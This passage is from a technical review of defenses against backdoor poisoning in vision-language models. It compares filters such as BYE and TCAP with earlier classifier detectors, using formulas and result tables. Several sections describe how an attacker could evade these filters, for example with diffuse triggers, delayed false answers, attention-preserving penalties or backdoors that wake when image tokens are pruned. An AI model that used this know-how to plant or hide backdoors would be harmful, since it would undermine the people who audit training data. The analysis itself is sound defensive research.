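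The baseline's best result was on Shadowcast, where it caught 50% of the poison and removed 5% of the clean data. This seems to conflict with the idea that a narrow subject makes poison look dense, since Shadowcast's poisoned images also share one subject. The number of poisoned examples may explain the difference. Shadowcast needs only a few dozen, too few to make a rare subject common, while Jian and Yang probably added 615.

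Training an encoder on the suspect data doesn't always help. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied a backdoor on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker changes 3% of the labels but none of the images. The paper tested a check that measures how often an image's label differs from those of its 20 nearest neighbors. On one pair of classes, dogs and cats, the check had an AUC of 54.6% with features from the poisoned model and 96.7% with features from a frozen DINOv2. A model trained on the false labels moves the mislabeled images toward the wrong class, where their neighbors have the same label. Training on the poison made false labels harder to detect in this experiment, although it made triggers easier to detect in Huang and colleagues' experiment. DPOison-VL has no false labels for a neighbor check to find, and nobody has tested the density scores on features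 from a model trained on its poison.

The space in which a filter looks for outliers can matter even more than the choice of encoder. In tests on image classifiers, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that effective poisons become isolated in gradient space early in training. An image that is isolated in gradient space can still have many close neighbors among CLIP embeddings.

A dense group of poisoned pictures could even help a defender who has already identified some of them. SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts from a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned or clean. It scores every other example i by

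p(i) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the confirmed examples, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of i and j, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean data, and τ sets how much the most similar examples count. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test without a trigger, including gradient matching. Attack success was then at most 5%, and less than 2% of the training data was lost.

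Finding the first poisoned examples is the hard part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of images with altered pixels and correct labels. SAGE also needs an encoder that responds to the perturbation. If the encoder captures only the green traffic light in an image, a confirmed poisoned example would make every clean picture of a green light look suspicious too.

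## Filtering by concentrated attention: Believe Your Eyes

An embedding filter misses poisoned images that its encoder represents much like clean ones, which may happen with a public encoder. Believe Your Eyes (BYE), an attention-based filter that Rong and colleagues released in May 2025, instead examines the model that the poison has already changed. In a model with a backdoor, attention should concentrate on the trigger, because a few altered pixels are enough to determine the answer.

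### Attention collapse

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token t a weight

w_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σₛ exp(q · k_s / √d),

where q is a vector computed from the current token, k_t is a vector computed from token t, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The weights add up to 1, and a token with a large weight contributes more to what the layer calculates next.

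LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture as 576 tokens, one for each cell of a 24 × 24 grid, so the attention weights on these tokens form a map of the picture. Rong and colleagues use the map for the first token of the answer. That token is the whole answer to a multiple-choice question. On a poisoned example, it determines whether the model starts to write "Backdoor Attack!", and the rest of the phrase is easy to predict from its beginning.

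For clean pictures, the attention weights were spread over the parts relevant to the question and stayed fairly stable from layer to layer. For pictures with a black square, they shifted toward the square, though only in some layers. Rong and colleagues named this effect attention collapse. Training should produce it, because the square is the only thing that the poisoned pictures share and the clean ones lack. The model can therefore reduce its loss on all the poisoned examples by responding to the square and ignoring everything else.

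*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, offers some independent support. It used a different technique to map which parts of two example pictures most influenced LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. The influence was sharply concentrated on a small patch trigger, but more spread out for a blended trigger.

### Measuring concentration

BYE averages the weights over all heads in a layer and scales them so that the weights on the image tokens, p_t, add up to 1. It then calculates the entropy

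H = −Σₜ p_t · ln p_t,

which is high when the weights are spread out and low when they are concentrated. If all 576 tokens have equal weight, H is ln 576, or about 6.36 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If four tokens share 90% of the weight and the other 572 share the rest evenly,

H = −0.9 · ln(0.9/4) − 0.1 · ln(0.1/572) ≈ 1.34 + 0.87 ≈ 2.2.

Four tokens is realistic. In a square picture, the black square is 1.5 grid cells wide, so it overlaps four cells when centered.

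The scaling is necessary because the model also attends to the question and other text. Rong and colleagues describe the weights as normalized, but their formula doesn't show this step. Without scaling, a model that spread 30% of its attention evenly over the picture would have an entropy of 2.27, almost the same as the entropy in the collapse example.

Averaging over heads can hide a trigger. Suppose 32 heads give the picture equal total weight, and one head puts all of that weight on the square while the other 31 spread it evenly. The entropy then falls only from 6.36 to 6.32. BYE can therefore detect a trigger only if it affects many heads in the same layer, or a few heads that account for most of the attention to the picture.

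### From entropy to a filtered dataset

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the suspect data.
2. Run the model on every training example and compute the entropy in each layer.
3. For each layer, fit two normal distributions to the entropies of all the examples.
4. Keep only the layers in which the two distributions are far enough apart.
5. Average each example's entropy over those layers.
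6. Fit two normal distributions to the averages, and remove the examples in the group with lower entropy.
7. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining examples.

Step 4 uses a separation index,

BSI = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two distributions and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. BYE keeps a layer if its index is at least 2.0. If the normal distributions describe the data well, a random example from the low group then has lower entropy than a random example from the high group at least 97.7% of the time.

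BYE needs no clean reference data, but it assumes any low-entropy group is the poison. A clean dataset that mixes questions about small icons with captions of whole scenes might also split into two groups. Rong and colleagues report no test on unpoisoned data, so it is unclear how much of a clean dataset BYE would delete.

The second training run nearly doubles the amount of computation. On ScienceQA, the first run takes about 1,170 weight updates and the second about 1,050, with one pass through the data between them to compute the entropies. Rong and colleagues trained on four graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each, but they don't report running times. Most developers could manage the extra run when fine-tuning with LoRA on 10,000 examples, but it would take much more computation with millions of pictures.

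Other defenses use attention without retraining the model. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* also attributes backdoors to an abnormal redistribution of attention, and corrects it as the model answers a query. *PurMM*, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, suppresses image tokens that receive abnormal attention. Like ZIP, these defenses have to run on every query.

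### Results with a black square

Rong and colleagues tested BYE on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, both fine-tuned with LoRA for three passes through the data. They used 6,218 training examples from ScienceQA and 10,000 from each of the other three datasets. Every test used their standard poison, with the black square in 10% of the training pictures. Clean performance is again measured by accuracy, or by a caption score on Flickr30k.

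| Model and dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean performance, before → after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 97.32 → 0.05 | 91.72 → 89.64 | 98.82 | 94.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 87.85 → 0.00 | 80.51 → 83.39 | 99.87 | 86.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 82.80 → 1.40 | 71.03 → 70.62 | 95.82 | 80.30 |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 99.90 → 0.00 | 72.01 → 72.81 | 99.80 | 99.40 |
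| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 97.12 → 8.97 | 91.47 → 92.07 | 92.40 | 97.91 |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 92.13 → 6.87 | 89.96 → 89.98 | 98.91 | 91.00 |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 76.60 → 12.40 | 48.55 → 47.17 | 95.74 | 82.00 |
| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 99.76 → 7.18 | 65.21 → 66.09 | 99.11 | 99.80 |

With LLaVA-1.5, the backdoor almost disappeared. On ScienceQA, only one of 2,017 triggered pictures (0.05%) still produced the attacker's answer, far fewer than with the image purifier ZIP. With InternVL2.5, about 7% to 12% still did. That is a large improvement, but the backdoor would still work for an attacker who can try several pictures.

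Filtering did little harm to ordinary performance. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by two points on ScienceQA, but the filter wrongly removed only about 7 of the 5,597 clean examples, too few to plausibly explain the drop. Accuracy rose by almost three points on IconQA, and the paper reports one figure per setting with no spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain much of both changes.

### Why the missed examples did so little

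The training-set sizes and recall figures show how many poisoned examples stayed in the data. The first column of figures below gives the share of triggered test images that did not produce the attacker's answer before filtering.

| Model and dataset | Trigger failed before filtering | Poisoned examples missed | Number left | Poison rate after filtering | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
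| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 2.68% | 5.31% | 33 | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5, IconQA | 12.15% | 13.60% | 136 | 1.5% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 17.20% | 19.70% | 197 | 2.2% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5, RSVQA | 0.10% | 0.60% | 6 | 0.1% | 0.00% |
| InternVL2.5, ScienceQA | 2.88% | 2.09% | 13 | 0.2% | 8.97% |
| InternVL2.5, IconQA | 7.87% | 9.00% | 90 | 1.0% | 6.87% |
| InternVL2.5, Flickr30k | 23.40% | 18.00% | 180 | 2.0% | 12.40% |
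| InternVL2.5, RSVQA | 0.24% | 0.20% | 2 | 0.02% | 7.18% |

LLaVA-1.5 trained on 197 poisoned captions and still ignored the trigger almost every time. One likely reason is that a small patch needs many examples to work. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger made LLaVA-1.5 write a fixed refusal 0.0% of the time when about 200 poisoned examples were added to 20,000 clean ones, and 99.3% of the time with about 1,000 poisoned examples. That patch was random noise in a varying position, which is probably harder to learn than a black square at the center, so the numbers don't carry over exactly.

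Rong and colleagues also tried deleting 20% of the training data at random. This should have left about 500 poisoned examples in ScienceQA, but attack success with LLaVA-1.5 was still 97.12%. For this trigger and dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed for a reliable backdoor is therefore probably between 33 and 500.

Another likely reason is that BYE misses the least harmful examples. In the table, the share of poisoned training examples that the filter missed is close to the share of test pictures on which the trigger failed. With both models, both shares are highest for Flickr30k and lowest for RSVQA. This could happen if some pictures hide the square, for instance because their center is already dark. The model would then attend to the square less, so the entropy would stay high and the filter would keep the example, but the example would also teach the model little about the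 trigger. Rong and colleagues don't compare individual examples, so this explanation is an inference from eight pairs of numbers.

It would also explain the weak recall on Flickr30k without assuming that captions pose a special difficulty. A filter that relies on the model's response to a trigger can't detect the trigger in pictures where the model doesn't respond to it.

InternVL2.5's results don't fit either explanation. On RSVQA, BYE left 2 poisoned examples among about 9,000, yet the attack still succeeded 7.18% of the time. Two examples could hardly have taught the model the backdoor. The second training run may have started from the poisoned weights, in which case part of the old backdoor could have survived, but the paper doesn't specify the starting point. InternVL2.5's learning rate was one-fifth of LLaVA-1.5's, so continued training would have changed its weights less and erased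 less of the backdoor. Rong and colleagues don't report training on data with all the poison removed, which would have helped to settle this. A developer can avoid the risk by discarding the LoRA matrices from the first run and starting again from the original model.

Missed poison is not always this harmless. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch failed completely at a 1% poisoning rate, but a blended-image trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time at the same rate.

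### Choosing the separation threshold

Rong and colleagues varied the minimum separation index for LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA.

| Minimum index | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 63.93 | 95.17 | 48.13 |
| 0.5 | 78.95 | 94.52 | 67.78 |
| 1.0 | 93.68 | 90.66 | 96.90 |
| 1.5 | 94.16 | 90.82 | 97.75 |
| 2.0 | 96.71 | 94.69 | 98.82 |
| 2.5 | 96.19 | 95.65 | 96.74 |
| 3.0 | No layer qualifies | – | – |

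Using all the layers finds just as many poisoned examples but discards more than one clean example for each. Any value from 1.0 to 2.5 works well. A defender couldn't repeat this comparison, because it requires knowing which examples are poisoned, but the value of 2.0 also gave an F1 of at least 87 on every other dataset.

The last row is less reassuring because even the most informative layer had an index below 3.0. An attacker who reduced the separation by a third would leave BYE with no layers to average, and the filter would stop working altogether instead of gradually missing more poison.

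The cutoff between low and high entropy also has to come from the data. Rong and colleagues tried flagging every example with entropy below 4.5 nats, which corresponds to even attention over about 90 tokens. With LLaVA-1.5, this fixed cutoff gave an F1 of 72.06 on Flickr30k but only 28.99 on RSVQA. K-means, a simpler way to divide the examples into two groups, did about as well as the normal distributions in most tests.

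### Several patches instead of one

The attack still failed when the patch was moved or redesigned. When the square appeared at a random position in each ScienceQA picture, precision and recall were both about 93%, and attack success after filtering was 0.19%. With a checkerboard patch, BYE caught 95.81% of the poison and attack success was 0.04%. However, precision fell to 80.10%, which means BYE discarded about 148 clean examples instead of 7.

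For their adaptive test, Rong and colleagues placed several patches at fixed grid points in each image. Precision was 78.81%, recall 88.56% and F1 83.40. By the same calculation as before, BYE left 71 poisoned examples and again discarded about 148 clean ones. After filtering, the attack succeeded 1.16% of the time and accuracy was 87.95%. Two identical squares placed symmetrically didn't defeat the filter either.

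This is a mild test. Adding patches gives the model more places to find the trigger, but doesn't force it to use them all. If one patch is enough to predict the false answer, attention can still concentrate on that one. Even if the model used every patch, the entropy would rise slowly as patches were added. If 90% of the weight were spread evenly over nine squares of four tokens each, the entropy would be 4.2 nats, compared with 2.2 for one square and 6.36 for even attention over all tokens.

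The paper also doesn't give the success rate of the scattered patches without a defense. If that attack was already weaker than the single square, the 1.16% is weaker evidence that the filter works. Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard more strictly by optimizing attacks against it and also measuring those attacks with no filter. An equally strict test of BYE would optimize the trigger to keep entropy normal and check that the backdoor still works.

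An attacker may be able to evade BYE without optimizing anything. A trigger spread over the whole image need not make the model concentrate its attention on a few tokens. Liu, Fang and Cong found that BYE often fails against such triggers and, on some newer models, even against a patch.

### Poison without a trigger

Shadowcast has no trigger, and its texts correctly describe what the images show. To predict a text about a low-fuel light, the model must use the tokens that show the light, as it would for an unaltered photograph. The encoder makes those tokens resemble an engine light, which changes what the model learns from them but not necessarily how many of them it uses. The entropy should therefore be about the same as for a clean picture of the light. The same reasoning applies to DPOison-VL.

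Even a visible patch may be hard to detect if the text is true. The model can then predict the answer from the rest of the picture, so training rewards it less for relying on the patch. Rong and colleagues tested only poison with the same false answer in every example, which rewards that reliance most.

The small number of poisoned examples is also an obstacle, since Shadowcast needed only about 1.4% poison and all the results for BYE come from data with 10%. Rong and colleagues expect fitting two normal distributions to work better than k-means when poison is scarce, but they don't test this. With so little poison and no clear difference in entropy, the two distributions would more likely separate ordinary pictures from each other, such as close-ups from wide scenes. If the separation were large enough, BYE would delete the close-ups and keep most of the poison.

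## Filtering by how attention is divided: TCAP

BYE works only if the trigger draws the model's attention to a small part of the picture. To avoid this limitation, Liu, Fang and Cong designed Tri-Component Attention Profiling (TCAP), which measures how the model divides its attention between the picture, the user's question and the fixed instructions around them, regardless of where in the picture the attention falls.

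### Why a diffuse trigger can keep entropy high

Suppose the model gives the image tokens a total attention weight of α, all of it on the S tokens that contain the trigger. Entropy is highest when each of these tokens has the same weight, α/S, so

H ≤ −S · (α/S) · ln(α/S) = α · ln(S/α).

A blended trigger covers all T image tokens, which raises the upper limit on entropy to α · ln(T/α). With α scaled to 1, as in BYE, a patch on four of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens limits entropy to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while a trigger on all of them allows up to 6.36 nats.

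Both formulas are upper limits, so they show only that entropy can stay high with a blended trigger. A model might recognize the blended picture from one conspicuous part, and its entropy would then fall as it does for a patch.

Liu, Fang and Cong tested BYE on ScienceQA at a 10% poisoning rate. With InternVL2.5, its F1 was 97.87 against a patch trigger but 0.00 against a blended trigger. Against the patch, its F1 was only 6.71 with LLaVA-NeXT and 25.05 with Qwen3-VL. The researchers suggest that attention collapse doesn't always occur in newer models.

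That fits LLaVA-NeXT, where BYE flagged about 12% of the data and caught only 7.40% of the poison, less than random removal would. It fits Qwen3-VL less well, where BYE caught 99.87% of the poison but flagged about 69% of all examples. Qwen3-VL's poisoned examples did tend to have low entropy, but BYE put the cutoff in the wrong place. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also found traces of collapse in both models. It used BYE's separation index to tell models with a patch backdoor from clean ones, with an F1 of 90.20 for LLaVA-NeXT and 93.88 for Qwen3-VL.

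With the blended trigger on LLaVA-NeXT, BYE flagged clean examples as poisoned because poisoned pictures sometimes had unusually high entropy. Its precision of 1.57% and recall of 14.31% imply that it left about 530 poisoned examples and at most a few dozen clean ones in the training set. The retrained model answered no ordinary question correctly and gave the attacker's string for every triggered picture.

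### Attention to instructions, image and question

For each attention head, TCAP adds up the weights that the first answer token gives to three parts of the input:

α_sys + α_vis + α_txt = 1.

The system part, α_sys, covers the standing instruction, such as "Answer with the correct option's letter directly", and the markers that structure the chat. The other two parts are the image tokens and the user's text.

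Poisoning hardly changes this division in most heads, but it changes it sharply in a few heads in the deeper layers. Some of these heads give a poisoned example's image much more weight and the system part much less, while others do the reverse. BYE averages over heads, which could hide such changes, so TCAP treats each head separately.

TCAP uses only the system share to detect poison. The system text is the same in every example, whereas a hard question or a crowded picture can change the other two shares even in clean examples.

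Liu, Fang and Cong think some heads extract the trigger while suppressing the safety limits in the instructions, and others keep the output coherent. They don't test this, and the instructions in their datasets specify the form of the answer and contain no safety rules.

### From heads to a filtered dataset

1. Fine-tune the model on all the suspect data, then record every head's system share for every training example.
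2. For each head in the last eight layers, rescale the shares to run from 0 to 1 and fit mixtures of one to five normal distributions. Keep the mixture that best balances fit against complexity.
3. Divide each mixture into a small group, presumed to be poison, and a large background group, and calculate how well they separate.
4. Keep the ten heads with the best separation.
5. Let each of these heads vote against an example if its probability of belonging to the small group exceeds 1 in 10,000.
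6. Combine the votes, and remove every example that is more likely poisoned than clean.
7. Fine-tune again on the rest.

The separation score in step 3 is

SS = 1 / (∫ min(f_t(x), f_b(x)) dx + ε),

where f_t and f_b are the densities of the small group and the background, each weighted by its share of the data, and ε is a tiny constant. The integral is the share of examples that even the best cutoff rule would put in the wrong group, so a score of 100 means about one error in 100.

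The score is biased toward very small groups, because the integral can't exceed the small group's share of the data. If a head's small group contains 1% of the examples, the head scores about 100 or more, even if the group overlaps the background completely. A head whose small group contains 10% of the examples, with an overlap of 2%, scores only 50. Heads that respond to a few odd clean examples can therefore outrank heads that respond to the poison.

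Step 6 uses the Dawid–Skene model, a method from 1979 for combining the judgments of observers whose error rates are unknown. Let r be the share of poisoned examples, a_h the chance that head h votes against a poisoned example, and b_h the chance that it votes against a clean one. If the heads err independently, the odds that an example is poisoned are

r/(1 − r) · ∏ a_h/b_h · ∏ (1 − a_h)/(1 − b_h),

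where the first product runs over the heads that voted against the example and the second over the rest. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the rates and the rates from the labels until both settle.

Suppose r is 10%, one reliable head has a = 0.95 and b = 0.02, and two noisy heads each have a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. If only the reliable head votes against an example, the odds that it is poisoned are 0.111 × 47.5 × 0.571² = 1.72, or a 63% probability. TCAP therefore removes the example, even though two of the three heads voted to keep it.

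Attention heads in the same network probably don't err independently. If several of them respond to the same harmless feature, such as an unusually long question, the method wrongly treats their agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Results by trigger and dataset

Liu, Fang and Cong fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters with LoRA for five passes through the data. The table gives F1 scores for TCAP, then BYE, on ScienceQA with 10% poison.

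| Trigger | Change to the picture | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Small patch | 100.00 / 97.87 | 99.92 / 6.71 | 96.43 / 25.05 |
| Blend | Second picture mixed in | 98.34 / 0.00 | 98.85 / 2.82 | 95.04 / 15.88 |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | 92.11 / 9.94 | 89.74 / 7.72 | 86.81 / 9.80 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 99.20 / 4.01 | 81.64 / 8.44 | 93.41 / 16.64 |
| FTrojan | Altered fine and medium frequencies | 85.24 / 9.58 | 88.23 / 9.20 | 82.93 / 17.30 |

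TCAP's precision was at least 87% throughout, so its weaker scores come mostly from poisoned examples it missed. It missed about 185 of 622 for WaNet with LLaVA-NeXT, and about 136 for SIG with Qwen3-VL. Liu, Fang and Cong report no attack success rates after filtering for SIG, WaNet or FTrojan, so their results don't show whether the missed examples were enough to keep those backdoors working.

They do report them for the blended trigger, on five datasets. PhD has yes-or-no questions meant to provoke false answers about pictures, DocVQA has questions about scanned documents, Recap-COCO has detailed captions, and SEED-Bench has general multiple-choice questions.

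| Dataset | InternVL2.5, attack success before → after | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 93.60 → 0.15 | 96.03 → 0.05 | 86.17 → 15.62 |
| PhD | 85.33 → 0.00 | 94.77 → 0.67 | 87.67 → 0.00 |
| DocVQA | 91.16 → 2.84 | 100.00 → 2.56 | 98.93 → 0.33 |
| Recap-COCO | 90.17 → 0.17 | 92.83 → 3.40 | 93.50 → 0.00 |
| SEED-Bench | 94.10 → 0.03 | 96.27 → 6.17 | 97.37 → 0.37 |

Ordinary performance fell by more than one point in only one of the 15 cases, InternVL2.5's captions, where the score dropped from 65.35 to 61.19. SampDetox did far worse on both measures in the same tests.

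The exception is Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, where the attack still succeeded 15.62% of the time. TCAP missed about 44 poisoned examples there, compared with 20 for InternVL2.5 and 14 for LLaVA-NeXT. A blended trigger can work with very little poisoned data, so the extra missed examples may explain the difference. Alternatively, some of the old backdoor may have survived, because the algorithm as written applies the second round of fine-tuning to the already poisoned model.

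TCAP also works on triggers in the question, which BYE's image entropy isn't designed to detect. When the trigger was the word "Hello!" before a ScienceQA question, F1 was 100 and attack success after filtering was 0% with all three models. HiddenKiller, which uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger, was harder to remove from the PhD dataset. After filtering, the attack still succeeded 23.93% of the time with InternVL2.5 and 6.77% with LLaVA-NeXT, but never with Qwen3-VL.

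### How much depends on the settings

Liu, Fang and Cong removed one part of TCAP at a time and measured F1 against the blended trigger.

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.34 | 98.85 | 95.04 |
| Average over heads instead of selected heads | 43.02 | 22.31 | 15.33 |
| Heads from all layers | 67.21 | 31.94 | 11.02 |
| Always two normal distributions | 65.57 | 48.53 | 54.25 |
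| Plain average of the votes | 51.70 | 63.10 | 63.01 |

Every part of TCAP seems necessary, though one figure is doubtful. In a separate test of how many layers to search, TCAP has an F1 of 89.94 on the blended trigger when it uses all of them. The test's other values match those for LLaVA-NeXT, but the table above reports 31.94 for that model after what looks like the same change.

The number of heads matters little for patches and blended pictures but a great deal for the faint wave pattern, SIG. For SIG, F1 was 1.43 with six heads, 62.10 with eight, 89.74 with ten and 79.66 with twelve. As with BYE's separation threshold, a defender can't find the best number by comparing F1 scores. Ten heads worked reasonably well on all three models, but a new model or dataset might need a different setting.

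### Results from other research groups

In *Beyond Static Cues*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran TCAP on two of the same models and got much worse results. The table compares attack success on ScienceQA after filtering.

| Trigger and model | Liu, Fang and Cong | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blended picture, InternVL2.5 | 0.15% | 41.1% |
| Blended picture, Qwen3-VL | 15.62% | 56.7% |
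| Added phrase, InternVL2.5 | 0.00% | 19.3% |
| Added phrase, Qwen3-VL | 0.00% | 21.4% |

For HiddenKiller with Qwen3-VL, TCAP's F1 was 4.2 and the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time. Averaged over all the models, datasets and attacks tested, TCAP reduced attack success from 98.7% to 44.4%, while BYE reduced it to 76.2%. TCAP did worst against backdoors that need one trigger in the image and another in the text, which still succeeded 71.8% of the time.

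Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival filter, EVO-Detect, which tracks attention and output probabilities over the first five answer tokens. After filtering with EVO-Detect, attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, but the method needs a small set of clean examples. In their tests, BYE and TCAP took about two seconds per example, so checking the 6,218 ScienceQA examples would take three to four hours on top of the two training runs.

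A third group, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), found that the attention signal itself is strong. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, they applied a simplified version of TCAP's score to LLaVA-1.5 and got an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 for patch, blended and warping triggers and for ISSBA, a hidden trigger that differs from picture to picture. AUC doesn't depend on where the defender puts the cutoff, so TCAP's trouble in the rerun may come less from the signal than from choosing the heads and the cutoff without labels. That would fit its sensitivity to the number of heads.

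### A false answer that ignores the instructions

Liu, Fang and Cong always used the same false answer, "Backdoor Attack!", and this could matter more than the choice of trigger. The phrase breaks the standing instruction in all five datasets, which ask for an option's letter, "yes" or "no", a phrase from the document, or a caption. When the model writes something else, the instruction is less useful to a head that normally uses it to produce a letter. TCAP may therefore be partly detecting that the model is ignoring its instructions. Poisoned examples with a wrong but correctly formatted answer, such as "B" instead of "A", would test this.

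Some evidence suggests that TCAP works less well against attacks that leave most of the answer intact. Guo and colleagues used the share of training examples that TCAP flags to judge whether a whole model has a backdoor. For each model and attack, they tested 24 clean copies and 24 copies trained with a 5% poisoning rate. Against patch attacks, this method had an F1 of about 90. Against BadToken, which replaces particular words in a caption, it identified only 2 of the 24 poisoned copies of InternVL2.5, 5 of LLaVA-NeXT and 1 of Qwen3-VL.

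The late position of the false words can't fully explain this, because BYE identified 20 or 21 of the 24 while also examining only the first answer token. But BYE measures attention within the picture, not attention to the instructions, so a caption that still follows the instructions would affect it less.

Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. Their simplified score had an AUC of only 0.69 for TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise faithful caption, but 0.96 for VLOOD, which does much the same.

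### Scarce poison and clean data

The TCAP tests used poison rates as low as 5%, but only on LLaVA-NeXT. At that rate, TCAP still caught all the patch examples. For SIG, precision was 81.22% and recall 82.35%, so it missed about 55 of 311 poisoned examples and discarded about 1% of the clean ones.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* gives some reason to expect that attention still shifts when poison is scarcer. Its defense, CleanSight, compares each query's attention to the image with its attention to the text. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, CleanSight detected at least 97% of triggered inputs. However, it checks each query against the normal range for clean inputs, while TCAP has to find the poisoned samples as a separate group within the dataset. If 1% of ScienceQA were poisoned, that group would have only 62 samples.

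Liu, Fang and Cong report no test on data without poison. BYE stops if no layer separates the examples well enough, but TCAP always keeps the ten best heads, even if they separate the examples poorly, so it may well discard some examples from a clean dataset. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that TCAP usually flags a smaller share of a clean dataset than of one with patch poison, but they don't report the shares. For comparison, *GradSentry* (2026), which filters training data for text-only models, kept an average of 97.17% of the examples in four clean datasets.

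### What an attacker would have to keep constant

To avoid TCAP, poisoned examples would have to keep the system share within its usual range in nearly every deep head. With 32 heads per layer, the last eight layers contain 256 heads, and the defender chooses among them after training. An attacker who only contributes data can't choose which heads learn to respond to it. This makes TCAP harder to evade deliberately than a filter based on a public encoder, which an attacker can run in advance.

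Liu, Fang and Cong did not test TCAP against an adaptive attack. The more likely danger is poison that barely changes how the model treats the instructions, or that affects the answer only after its first token. Huang and colleagues tested EVO-Detect against such delays. When the false content began five tokens late, a backdoor with triggers in both picture and text succeeded 36.7% of the time after filtering. Extending EVO-Detect's window from five tokens to twelve reduced this to 13.3%. TCAP examines only one token, and nobody has reported how it handles delayed answers.

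An attacker who runs the training has more control and can add penalties that keep attention close to normal. When the CleanSight paper tested such penalties, CleanSight still detected at least 92% of triggered inputs, and the attacks then succeeded at most 7.4% of the time. Three kinds of penalty are too few to support the paper's conclusion that a backdoor can't fully hide its effect on attention and still work. The tests also concern CleanSight's signal rather than TCAP's.

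Zhang and colleagues instead trained a backdoor that stays inactive until the operator discards some image tokens to save computing. TCAP's simplified score had an AUC of 0.67 when they inspected the model with all its image tokens and 0.87 with the reduced set. This attack also requires control of the training run, which a customer who only uploads data to a fine-tuning service doesn't have.

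## Hidden states, gradients and scans of the finished model

BYE and TCAP measure a model's attention. Other detectors examine its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Researchers began using hidden states to find poisoned examples in 2018, when the models under attack were classifiers that assigned each input one label from a fixed list.

### Two detectors built for classifiers

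In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a classifier on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example. They sort these vectors by class, reduce each to ten numbers, and use k-means to split every class into two groups. If an attacker has added a sticker to pictures of stop signs and labeled them as speed limits, the network gives them the same label as real speed-limit signs, but from different features. The real and false speed-limit signs should therefore fall into different groups.

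K-means always produces two groups, even when a class is clean. The most reliable way to tell whether a group was poison was to train a second network without it and have that network classify the excluded pictures. If it classifies them as stop signs, they are probably poison. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, activation clustering had an F1 of nearly 100, compared with 15.8 for the same clustering on raw pixels.

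Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two groups. For each class, they subtract the average hidden state h̄ from every hidden state hᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top singular vector v is the direction in which the examples vary most. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction,

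sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples expected, and trains a new network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, this usually left 10 or fewer poisoned images. In the hardest case in the main results, it left 57 of 250, but attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

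### Why the class labels mattered

If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the poison's average hidden state differs from the clean average by Δ, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε) · ‖Δ‖²

to the variance in the direction of Δ. Spectral signatures work when this is larger than the ordinary variation among clean examples. Within one class, it often is. But a mixed dataset has other large groups, and the same formula applies to them. If half the pictures are charts and half are photographs, their difference contributes 0.25‖Δ‖², while 1% poison contributes only 0.0099‖Δ‖². The poison would have to differ from clean data five times as much as charts differ from photographs before it determined the top direction.

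Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a more varied class, "pets", and still removed all the poison hidden there. Chen and colleagues, discussing a similar test with digits, suggest this works because a network doesn't have to learn the differences between kinds of picture that share a label. A vision-language model has to learn such differences, because a chart and a photograph need different answers.

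Free-text answers don't sort examples into classes as labels do. Two captions of the same scene may share hardly any words, and the answer "yes" can belong to thousands of unrelated pictures. CUBE, a defense for text models, therefore clusters the hidden states of the whole dataset. *GradSentry* tested it on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, with 10% of the examples poisoned. CUBE caught all the examples poisoned with a rare-word trigger, but its F1 of 39.67 implies that it also discarded about 34% of the clean ones. It discarded 34% of the same dataset when none of it was poisoned, so it was probably removing natural groups of questions.

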